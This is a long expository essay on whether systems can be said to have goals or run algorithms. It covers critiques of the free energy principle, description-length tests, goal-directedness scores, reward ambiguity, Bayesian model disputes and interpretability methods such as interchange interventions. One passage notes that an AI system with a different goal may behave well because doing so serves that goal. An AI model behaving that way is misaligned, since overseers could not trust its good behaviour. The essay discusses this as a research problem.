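Calling the FEP a tautology assumes that it has been proved. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) checked the proof and found counterexamples to the original version of its central result. They showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket, and that important steps in rewriting the equations of motion needed unstated assumptions. They added that these problems did not rule out the general idea. Friston and two colleagues replied in the same year that the criticisms concerned an early formulation, and used them to discuss what later formulations require.

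*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examines how often the requirements are met in some of the simplest systems, in which every influence is linear and the parts are weakly connected. Even there, the requirements held only for a narrow range of settings. The systems that met them lacked an asymmetry between perceiving and acting, and a living thing without that asymmetry would be very unusual.

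They also found a problem in the step from tracking to inference, which the stone illustrates. When its surface is at 20 degrees, the core is at 18 on average, but it may be at 12 after a cold night or 24 after a hot afternoon, and how it changes next depends on which. The argument uses a description of how the average core temperature changes as if it described how the actual temperature changes, which is correct only if the stone's history doesn't matter.

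These results show that we can't assume a lizard minimises free energy just because it persists, though they don't show that the FEP is false of every system. Defenders have since reformulated the FEP in terms of whole paths through time, which removes the need for a steady state. They have also argued that systems with very many parts nearly always have approximate Markov blankets. That argument makes the FEP more widely applicable, but it also means that finding an approximate blanket around something tells us less about it. The 2025 paper still starts from a steady state, and it equates the fall in surprise with the fall in free energy only near the most probable state, which is far from the state of an animal dying of cold.

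### Two meanings of "blanket" and two of "minimise"

Other critics accept the mathematics for the sake of argument but object to what people conclude from it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) distinguish Pearl blankets, which are sets of variables in a statistical model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, such as cell membranes.

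Suppose we model a basking lizard as a chain in which the sun warms a rock, the rock warms the lizard's skin, and the skin affects its brain. In this model, the skin is the brain's Pearl blanket. If we leave the skin out, the rock becomes the blanket, even though it isn't part of the lizard. The boundary moved because we changed the model. The statistics alone can't justify including the skin, so we need a reason from elsewhere, such as biology, to conclude that the skin is the lizard's real boundary.

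*Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?* (Williams, 2021) finds a similar shift in meaning in the claim that organisms must minimise free energy. The claim may mean that we can *redescribe* anything that maintains itself as minimising free energy. This is plausibly true of all such systems but tells us nothing important about how brains work. Or it may mean that organisms maintain themselves *by* minimising free energy. This would tell us a great deal about brains, but the general argument doesn't establish it. The FEP seems both universal and informative only if we switch between the two meanings.

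Mann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ball bearing that rolls to the lowest point nearby. We can treat it as though it were trying to minimise its gravitational energy. An animal might also always seek the lowest point nearby, to hide from predators. The same description fits both, but only the animal might use a representation of the landscape to get there.

Colombo and Wright reconstruct Friston's argument for the free energy principle as six premises and a conclusion. Several of the connections between physics, biology and information theory are stipulations. In particular, the argument works if we define adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps average surprise low. The conclusion is that any system that minimises free energy will hold itself together. Friston has also claimed that systems that do not minimise free energy cannot exist. This is the converse claim, and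 it needs its own argument.

Colombo and Wright also set out the objection of mechanists, who think that we explain a biological process by finding its parts and showing how they work together. A free-energy description leaves the parts out. Defenders can answer with predictive coding, a proposal about neurons in which higher layers of the brain send predictions down and lower layers send errors back up. This proposal is a claim about implementation, and it could be false. Predictive coding also can't be how bacteria minimise free energy, because bacteria have no neurons. Even if the proposal is right about brains, a mechanist will say that predictive coding, rather than the FEP, is the explanation. Colombo and Wright think that biology has room for research that starts from first principles alongside research that starts from parts, and they don't conclude that anyone should abandon the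 FEP.

### Fourth step: separate the principle from what someone added to it

When someone says that a system does something *because* of the free energy principle, we should list the assumptions the conclusion needs and find out which of them the principle supplies. If Byrnes's test produces a counterexample, the conclusion depends on a further assumption, and we should check that assumption by experiment.

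The claim that a lizard must anticipate when its surroundings will warm up rests on the first assumption of active inference, that the animal has beliefs about the future. It doesn't follow from the FEP alone, because a lizard that hatched with the fixed rule "leave when hot, come back when cold" could survive without anticipating anything. To test the claim, we could switch on a heat lamp at noon every day for several weeks. If the lizard starts to go to the lamp shortly before noon, and still goes on a day when we leave the lamp off, we have some evidence that it anticipates the heat. If it moves only once the lamp is on, we have no evidence of anticipation, although the FEP would apply to it just as well.

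The second assumption, that the lizard chooses by expected free energy, needs a different experiment. We could offer it two equally warm and safe shelters, one with flickering light and irregular noises. An animal that cared only about warmth and safety would have no preference. If the lizard minimises *G* and can perceive the flicker and the noise, it should prefer the quiet shelter, because what it will observe there is easier to predict. We would have to fix its preferred states in advance, because otherwise we could explain any choice afterwards by saying the lizard preferred that shelter.

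## Comparing rival descriptions on behaviour alone

An experiment like the one with the two shelters can count against one description of a lizard, but usually several descriptions fit an animal's behaviour fairly well and each gets something wrong. To compare them, we need a measure of how well each one fits. It must also penalise complexity, because we can make a description fit any behaviour by adding enough exceptions.

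### Patterns and short descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) bases a test on the length of a message. Dennett used one program to make six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The dots in each row alternated between ten black and ten white, so that the rows together formed five black bars. The program also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random, and the number of errors varied between pictures. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest picture and impossible to see in the worst.

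Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of each picture. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, we can describe the bars and then list the few dots that break the pattern, which takes far fewer bits. For the worst picture, the list of exceptions is so long that we save nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

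Dennett argued that sending the single letter "F" for the worst picture does not count as a shorter description, because the names must belong to a system that covers every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so the names would have to be as long as the full list. A single letter is enough only because the sender and receiver have already agreed on six pictures, much as the mapping onto Putnam's rock already contained the computation.

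We can do the same accounting for choices. Suppose a lizard chooses 20 times between a warm box and a cool one. Listing the choices takes 20 bits, which is also the cost if we treat each one as the flip of a coin. Now suppose someone describes the lizard as seeking a body temperature of 35 degrees. This description gives a probability of 0.9 to one of the boxes each time, and it is right in 18 of the 20 trials. An efficient code spends −log₂ *p* bits on an outcome with probability *p*, so a correct prediction costs 0.152 bits and a mistake costs 3.322. The total is

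18 × 0.152 + 2 × 3.322 ≈ 9.4 bits

The description therefore saves about 10.6 bits, and it is worth using only if stating it takes fewer bits than that. If we picked it from 1,000 descriptions that we would have been equally willing to use, identifying it takes about 10 bits, which leaves a small net saving. If we picked it from 2,000, identifying it takes about 11 bits, and we would do better to model the choices as coin flips. With 200 choices and the same success rate, the description would save about 106 bits, which is enough to justify using it in either case.

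Describing the lectern as wanting to stay where it is fails this test, because adding a belief and a desire makes the description longer without improving any prediction.

Dennett did not think there had to be one best pattern. He imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Suppose that Jones's description of our lizard takes 5 bits to state and is right 18 times in 20, that Brown's takes 12 bits and is always right, and that both give the choice they predict a probability of 0.9. Jones has the shorter total description length after 20 choices (14.4 bits against 15.0), but at the same rates Brown has the shorter one after 40 (18.1 bits against 23.8). Both patterns are still real by Dennett's test, and he thought Jones might reasonably keep the simpler one because it lets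 him make more bets in the same time.

Dennett went further with an example in which two people interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations might predict her behaviour about equally well for years and still give different predictions of a momentous decision. Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact that settles which of them had described her real beliefs. He allowed that someone could have predicted the decision by looking more closely at what led up to it, but that person would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

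A real pattern in this sense is weak evidence of what produced it. Dennett made a second set of pictures by starting with blurred clusters of dots and sharpening their edges, and they also looked like black bars. He thought it could be rational to call a picture "bars" and ignore which process made it, even with good evidence about the process. That is fine for an as-if claim, but because different processes can produce the same pattern, an implementation claim needs more than a short description of behaviour.

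### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They compared two families of descriptions. A *device* description gives the system's response to each input directly. An *agent* description gives a goal, and we work out the responses by asking what would best achieve it. If we start by giving the two families equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

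*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

Here *M* is the probability that a family gives to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the descriptions in it.

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depends on which of six things is in front of the object and which of four directions it last moved in. That makes 24 situations, and in each one, every set of probabilities for the four moves is equally likely at the outset. In the agent descriptions, the object is heading for one of the balloons. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the method averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

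Suppose the object is already moving right across open floor and takes five more steps to the right, towards the red balloon and away from the other three. The situation is the same at each step, so the device family gives a move to the right a higher probability each time it recurs. The five probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, and their product is 1/56. The agent family gives a probability of 1/4 to the red balloon being the goal and 1/6 to five best moves in a row, for a product of 1/24. The other three goals add almost nothing. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore about 0.7.

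If the path had wound through five different situations, earlier moves would not have helped the device family predict later ones, and the path's probability under that family would have been (1/4)⁵, or 1/1024. The probability of an agent would then be about 0.98. A winding route to a goal is better evidence of that goal than a straight route, because a simple habit explains the winding one less well.

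These are some of the results from the grid, given as the negative logarithm of *M* in nats, so lower values mean a better fit.

| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
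| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats means that the moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. The object that switched goals was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a version in which goals can change. With a fixed goal, the agent family's figure would have been 92.1, and the object would have been classified as a device.

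For the random moves, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the object is a device. But if we treat all four moves as equally likely every time, describing 100 moves takes 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. This is less than either family needed, so by Dennett's test neither had found a pattern. The 0.92 means only that the device description was the less bad of two bad ones. The comparison should have included the description that treats the moves as random. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to describe if we only want to reproduce its statistics, since we can model a tossed coin by tossing a coin.

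The result also depends on which goals are on the list. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device by a margin of at least 17 nats. Orseau and colleagues noted that one might say it wanted to avoid walls, but they had included only the balloons as goals. They accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

They also considered including every possible computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. This creates a different problem. We can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a fixed-length program that does the planning, so the agent description can never be ahead by more than a fixed number of bits, however long we watch. One remedy they suggest is to penalise programs for running time as well as length.

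Their best example for the lizard dispute is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A high probability of being an agent therefore doesn't show that anything inside the system plans ahead.

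### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two families with a score. For a given goal, the method finds the most random behaviour that would achieve each level of success. The score is how much better than chance the best of these behaviours predicts what the system does.

In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for chance, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. By the same calculation, our lizard, which saved 10.6 bits over 20 choices, scores about 0.37.

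The score is zero if the system can't affect the goal, as when a lizard moves around a room that is equally warm everywhere. The score doesn't account for how much information it takes to state the goal. When the observer has a class of possible goals rather than a single one, the method uses the goal that best predicts the system's behaviour, so adding goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it. We can compare the scores of two systems fairly only if we use the same class for both.

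A clumsy animal would get a low score even if it was trying hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures performance against what the system could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a lizard with poor eyesight could find the warm box in 16 of 20 trials at best, and would find it in 10 by chance. If the lizard finds the box in 13 trials, it scores 0.5, because 13 is halfway between 10 and 16. The measure needs a separate estimate of the lizard's ability, and a score above 1 would show that the estimate was wrong.

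*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. That conclusion seems too strong for scores like MacDermott's. The observer chooses the class of goals, but how well those goals predict the behaviour is then a matter of fact.

Such a score can easily be over-interpreted, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that rates an AI system's purpose by whether it keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The paper describes the lowest level as "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." We can check the second part of that description by watching the system, but the first part is about its internal workings, and AlphaGo's policy network shows that a system can merely react and still behave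 as though it had a goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as AI systems become more capable. A system with a different goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal. Two goals can then produce the same behaviour, and a score based on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

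### When different goals produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Its basic difficulty has been known since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work in 2000. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the maximum. McGregor and colleagues proved that even if we require a deterministic system's behaviour to be the unique best policy, we can easily meet that requirement if we may invent the system's beliefs and goals.

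Those results assume an agent that makes no mistakes. Real agents do make them, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this makes the problem worse. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. Any reward at all is compatible with any policy if we choose a suitable planner. For a lizard that goes to the sun when cold and the shade when hot, these four pairs all predict the same moves:

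| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | 1 for moving towards 35 degrees |
| Chooses the worst action | −1 for moving towards 35 degrees |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule, "sun when cold, shade when hot" | Always 0 |
| Takes whatever pays most immediately | 1 for choosing sun when cold or shade when hot |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pair is not the right one. Any pair has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The third pair adds only a few words to that description, so it is nearly as short as a pair can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as short as the first.

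They then argue that, at least for a human being, the pair people would consider correct is longer because it has to record our systematic mistakes. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the correct pair is longer is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The earlier parts of their argument assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the correct pair could have the shortest description.

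A short description can show that a policy is regular, but not how to divide it into what the agent wants and how well it pursues that. Orseau and colleagues can make this division because they assume in advance how the planner works. Even then, their formula would give the same score to an object that always moved towards a balloon and one that always moved away, if each had only two moves available. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same property, and they suggest adding a minus sign to the score of systems that do worse than chance.

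Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what the agent prefers. We can remove some of the rest by changing the conditions. If the warm box has always been on the left, a lizard that likes warmth and one that likes the left behave alike until we swap the boxes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency based on this idea, under which an agent would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently.

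Swapping the boxes also counts against a fixed rule such as "go left when cold", if its defender committed to it beforehand. But the swap can't distinguish the first two pairs in the table, because an animal that chooses the worst action by one scale chooses the best by the reverse scale, whatever its surroundings. For a lizard, this may be only a difference in notation. It matters if we want to give an agent what it wants, because a machine that accepted the second pair as a description of a person would work against them.

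To go further, we have to assume something about the planner. Researchers usually assume that mistakes are random and that more serious ones are rarer. But if a lizard regularly stays in the sun five minutes too long, an observer who assumes random mistakes will conclude that it likes being too hot. Researchers have also assumed particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Another option is to learn how the planner works from cases where we already know the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that we can't deduce them from observation alone. People mostly agree about what others want because they share many of these assumptions.

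### The dispute over Bayesian models

Psychologists have argued about a similar freedom in Bayesian models of human thought. Such a model has a prior (what people believe beforehand), a likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) and often a utility function, which plays the same role as the reward. Bowers and Davis complained in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers adjust all three after seeing the results.

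One example is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Yair Weiss and two colleagues explained it by a prior belief that things move slowly. Suppose this prior is centred on a speed of 0 with a variance of 25, and an object moves at 10. If the eye's error has a variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 9.6. In fog, where low contrast raises the error variance to 25, the estimate falls to 5. But they said they had no direct evidence for the prior. When later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, one of the two colleagues and another researcher said that a prior which increased at high speeds could also account for that.

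Goalkeepers facing a penalty save more shots when they wait to see where the ball is going, but nearly all of them jump early. One group of researchers argued that jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal after standing still. Bowers and Davis thought this explanation was reasonable, but pointed out that the researchers could also have called waiting optimal if goalkeepers had done that instead.

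In one reasoning puzzle, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and have to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. They should turn over the A and the 7, but they often choose the 2 and rarely the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that the A and the 2 are the most informative cards if As and 2s are rare. To fit other experiments with similar rules, they had to assume that the things the rules mentioned were common. They suggested that people treat the rule as a conjecture in some tasks and as an assertion in others.

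A year earlier, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had criticised what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism for neglecting psychological mechanisms. *The imaginary fundamentalists* (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) replied that no such school existed, and that Bayesian researchers study algorithms and compare models rigorously. *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (Jones and Love, 2011), a response to commentators, said that the original article had called for a clearer separation between advances in the mathematics of inference and contributions to theory.

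Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) gave the fullest reply to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They said that most Bayesian models belong to Marr's computational level. These models describe the problem people are solving and its ideal solution, much as aerodynamics helps to explain how birds fly without describing their muscles. They also distinguished models, which experiments can refute, from the Bayesian framework, which is a set of tools for making models and can only be productive or unproductive.

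This answers the objection that a good fit doesn't show that the brain multiplies priors by likelihoods, since a model at the computational level doesn't imply that it does. Bowers and Davis's rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), quoted Bayesian researchers who did seem to claim that the brain does this. Those researchers would need evidence about the algorithm the brain uses. The distinction between models and frameworks is also sound, but it has the same drawback as the comparison of the free energy principle with calculus. If no result can count against the framework, the success of one model is no evidence that the framework is true.

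The reply is a much weaker answer to the complaint about adjusted priors. If the content of a Bayesian model is a set of claims about the problem people are solving, as Griffiths and colleagues say, then the prior and the utility function are the hypothesis and need to be checked independently. They also point out that rival models have adjustable parts, and Bowers and Davis agree. That is a reason to be stricter with the rivals, but it doesn't support a prior chosen to fit the results.

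Researchers can do better, as an experiment by Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum shows. They asked people to predict how long a man would live, given that he was now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. People's answers were often close to those of a Bayesian model whose prior came from actual life spans. Another group then matched the data just as well with a rule of thumb that used only two remembered cases, though the Bayesian model did better than that rule in later experiments. Bowers and Davis suggested a still simpler alternative, that people know life expectancy is about 75 and add a few years if the man is already older than that.

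This exchange also bears on Bowers and Davis's charge that Bayesian researchers rarely test their models against others. Griffiths and colleagues gave several counterexamples, including a study that compared Bayesian models with seven alternatives, but these only partly answer a claim that such tests are rare. They added that functional and mechanistic explanations need not compete, which is true of aerodynamics and muscles as explanations of flight. But the two explanations of life-span predictions do compete, because if people can get the same answers by remembering two cases, their answers are no longer good evidence that they know the whole distribution. A later critique, *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, also questions how researchers select their tasks and models. A model's success with a measured prior is weaker evidence if researchers report only the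 tasks in which it worked.

### Fifth step: make the descriptions predict in advance

Before a new set of trials, the supporters of each description should write down the probability it gives to every possible outcome. The descriptions compared should include a simple habit and pure chance. Anyone who attributes a goal to the agent should also say how the agent gets from the goal to an action. If they adjust a prior or a reward after the trials, they should add the bits needed to specify the adjustment to the length of the description. Picking a prior from 1,000 candidates to fit the results adds about 10 bits, which is nearly as many as our first description of the lizard saved.

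We should also compare the descriptions on trials where their predictions differ. Suppose the warm box has been on the left for 20 trials, and a lizard that started each trial cold went left in 18 of them. If "it seeks warmth" and "it goes left when cold" both give their predictions a probability of 0.9, encoding the lizard's choices takes 9.4 bits under either description, so we can't choose between them. We then swap the boxes and run 20 more trials, and the lizard goes left 5 times and right 15 times. With the same probabilities, encoding these choices takes 18.9 bits under "it seeks warmth" and 50.6 under "it goes left when cold". The warmth description is far better, but it barely improves on chance, which takes 20 bits.

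The order of the choices matters too. Suppose the lizard went left in the first five trials and right in the rest, and someone had proposed beforehand that it would keep going to the old warm side until it learned that the warm side had changed. Stating when the switch happened takes about 4.3 bits, and 20 correct predictions take 3.0, so this description takes only 7.4 bits in total. That would be good evidence that the lizard had learned something, but the simple *Q* rule, PPO and many other learning algorithms could produce such a switch.

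## Looking inside: tests of whether a system runs an algorithm

To find out which algorithm made the lizard switch sides, we have to look inside its brain, and we need a standard for what counts as finding the algorithm there. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed one in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism behind it. The model's variables must correspond to parts of the mechanism or to what those parts do, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. This is the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M.

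One model they examined describes people who wag both index fingers gradually faster. Above a certain speed, fingers that started out of phase fall into phase. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz predicted this switch with an equation for a single variable, the phase difference between the fingers. But the phase difference is a feature of the movement we want to explain, and nothing in the equation stands for a muscle or a neuron. The model therefore predicts the switch without meeting the requirement. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) describes 3M as a way to separate models like this from those that explain.

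A claim that a system implements a computation has to meet 3M, whether or not every good explanation does. 3M is close to Chalmers's requirement that the system have separate parts that affect one another according to the computation's rules.

### Finding a quantity without finding its use

The easiest part of this to check is whether the system contains information about a quantity. Researchers usually train a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the quantity from recordings of the system. If the probe succeeds, the recordings contain information about the quantity, but the system may not use it. For example, an engineer could work out a car's speed from the vibration of its wing mirror, but holding the mirror still would not slow the car.

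Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found the same gap in artificial neural networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Using probes, they could recover an intermediate quantity from almost everywhere they looked, but when they altered the networks' activity, they found only a few places where the quantity affected the answer as hypothesised.

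Jonas and Kording (2017) give a more thorough warning in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, so they had far better data than anyone has about a brain.

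A few transistors switched on more often when the last pixel displayed had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording showed five of these transistors, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They thought the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The processor does use both, so the decoded quantities were real, but knowing about them hardly helps explain how the chip adds two numbers.

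Disabling a system's parts is an intervention, but it can still mislead us about what those parts do. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors help carry out small operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game.

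The test was in some ways unfair to the methods, as Jonas and Kording partly acknowledge. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip did little more than start them up. Brains also differ from processors in many ways. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if somebody proposed it. The main thing missing from the experiment seems to be such a proposal. If we disable a transistor without a hypothesis about what it does, we may learn that a game needs it, but we have no specific result to predict.

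### Swapping states between two runs

Causal abstraction provides such predictions. According to this theory, an algorithm correctly describes a system if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the system. Geiger and colleagues applied it to artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. The activity of each layer determines the activity of the next. These networks make good test cases because researchers can copy and overwrite any part of their activity.

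Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. We suspect that it first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds *c*. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from one run into another.

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The intermediate sum *a* + *b* is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). The intermediate sum is now 9 and the output is 15.
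3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the intermediate 3 with the 9. The output is 9 + 3, or 12, which is our prediction.
4. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold *a* + *b*.
5. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite those neurons with the recorded activity, and let the later layers continue as usual.
6. Check whether the network outputs 12.

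We don't need to know which pattern of activity stands for 9, because the network produces the pattern itself. We also learn more from the outcome than whether the hypothesis passed the test.

| Output | What it suggests about the neurons |
|---|---|
| 6 | The later layers ignore them, or other neurons make up for the change. |
| 9 | They carry one of the three numbers. |
| 12 | They carry two of the numbers, or the sum of two. |
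| 15 | They carry all three numbers, or the total. |

Any other output would suggest that the neurons do something we haven't thought of, or that the swap put the network in a state it can't handle.

A failed test is evidence against the combined claim that the network runs the algorithm and does so in the proposed location. If the network outputs 6, it may still compute *a* + *b* in other neurons, or compute it in these neurons and keep a second copy of the result elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that disabling part of a network sometimes does not change its behaviour because redundant pathways compensate.

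Even in this textbook case, a successful swap does not show that the neurons hold *a* + *b*. The output would also be 12 if they held *b* + *c* (1 + 11) or *a* + *c* (10 + 2), because each number in the second input is three more than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds six. We should instead take the second state from (2, 4, 7), which gives an output of 9 if the neurons hold *a* + *b*, 11 if they hold *a* + *c* and 12 if they hold *b* + *c*.

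Even an output of 9 wouldn't show that the neurons have added *a* and *b*, because they might still carry the two numbers separately. Swapping the whole group would give 9 in either case, since the final answer depends only on the sum. To tell the cases apart, we would have to look for a smaller part of the group that carries *a* alone. Swapping that part would give 2 + 2 + 3, or 7.

### What the accuracy score measures

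One swap is not enough, so researchers make many and report the interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100 per cent, and an approximate one if it is lower. However, an exact abstraction must hold for every possible swap, and researchers normally test only a sample.

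Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a network can answer every ordinary test question correctly and still get less than 100 per cent on this score, because it has found a good solution other than the one we hypothesised.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A network that scores 70 per cent might follow the algorithm loosely on all inputs, or follow it exactly on most inputs and do something else on the rest. Geiger and colleagues looked for the second possibility by finding large sets of inputs within which every swap succeeded. Researchers can also combine several algorithms, each covering the inputs it fits.

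The score also needs a baseline. Suppose the variable we are testing is either yes or no, with both values equally common. In half of all random swaps, the new value is the same as the old one, so the algorithm predicts no change. A group of neurons that did nothing would pass all of those swaps and score at least 50 per cent. It would be fairer to report a separate score for the swaps that should change the output.

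### Several algorithms in one network

Even a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These have different intermediate steps, so we should be able to ask which steps a network uses.

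This network was small enough for them to try every possibility. They first searched for circuits, which are parts of a network that can perform its task with everything else removed. They found 85 that gave perfect answers, and on average they could consistently interpret each one as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

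One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activity above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". We would have to look at the neuron's role in the larger system to choose between them, as with the voltage circuit that could compute AND or OR.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

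Some of these explanations probably differ very little, since a circuit that works will often still work with an unnecessary connection added. XOR is also especially easy to explain in many ways because it has only four possible inputs. That leaves only sixteen pairs of inputs between which to swap a variable's value, so few tests can distinguish rival algorithms. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

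They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. If we only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. That's reasonable for an engineer, but someone who claims that a system runs one algorithm and not another needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about realists, who think that each network implements a particular algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, many incompatible circuits remained after they had selected for small size.

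Work on larger models suggests that some of this multiplicity is harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, researchers may locate a computation in different parts of a network and still agree on what the network computes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first study varied the inputs and kept the task fixed. They suggest that a researcher's choice of method can matter more than the choice of examples.

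The model's confidence also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

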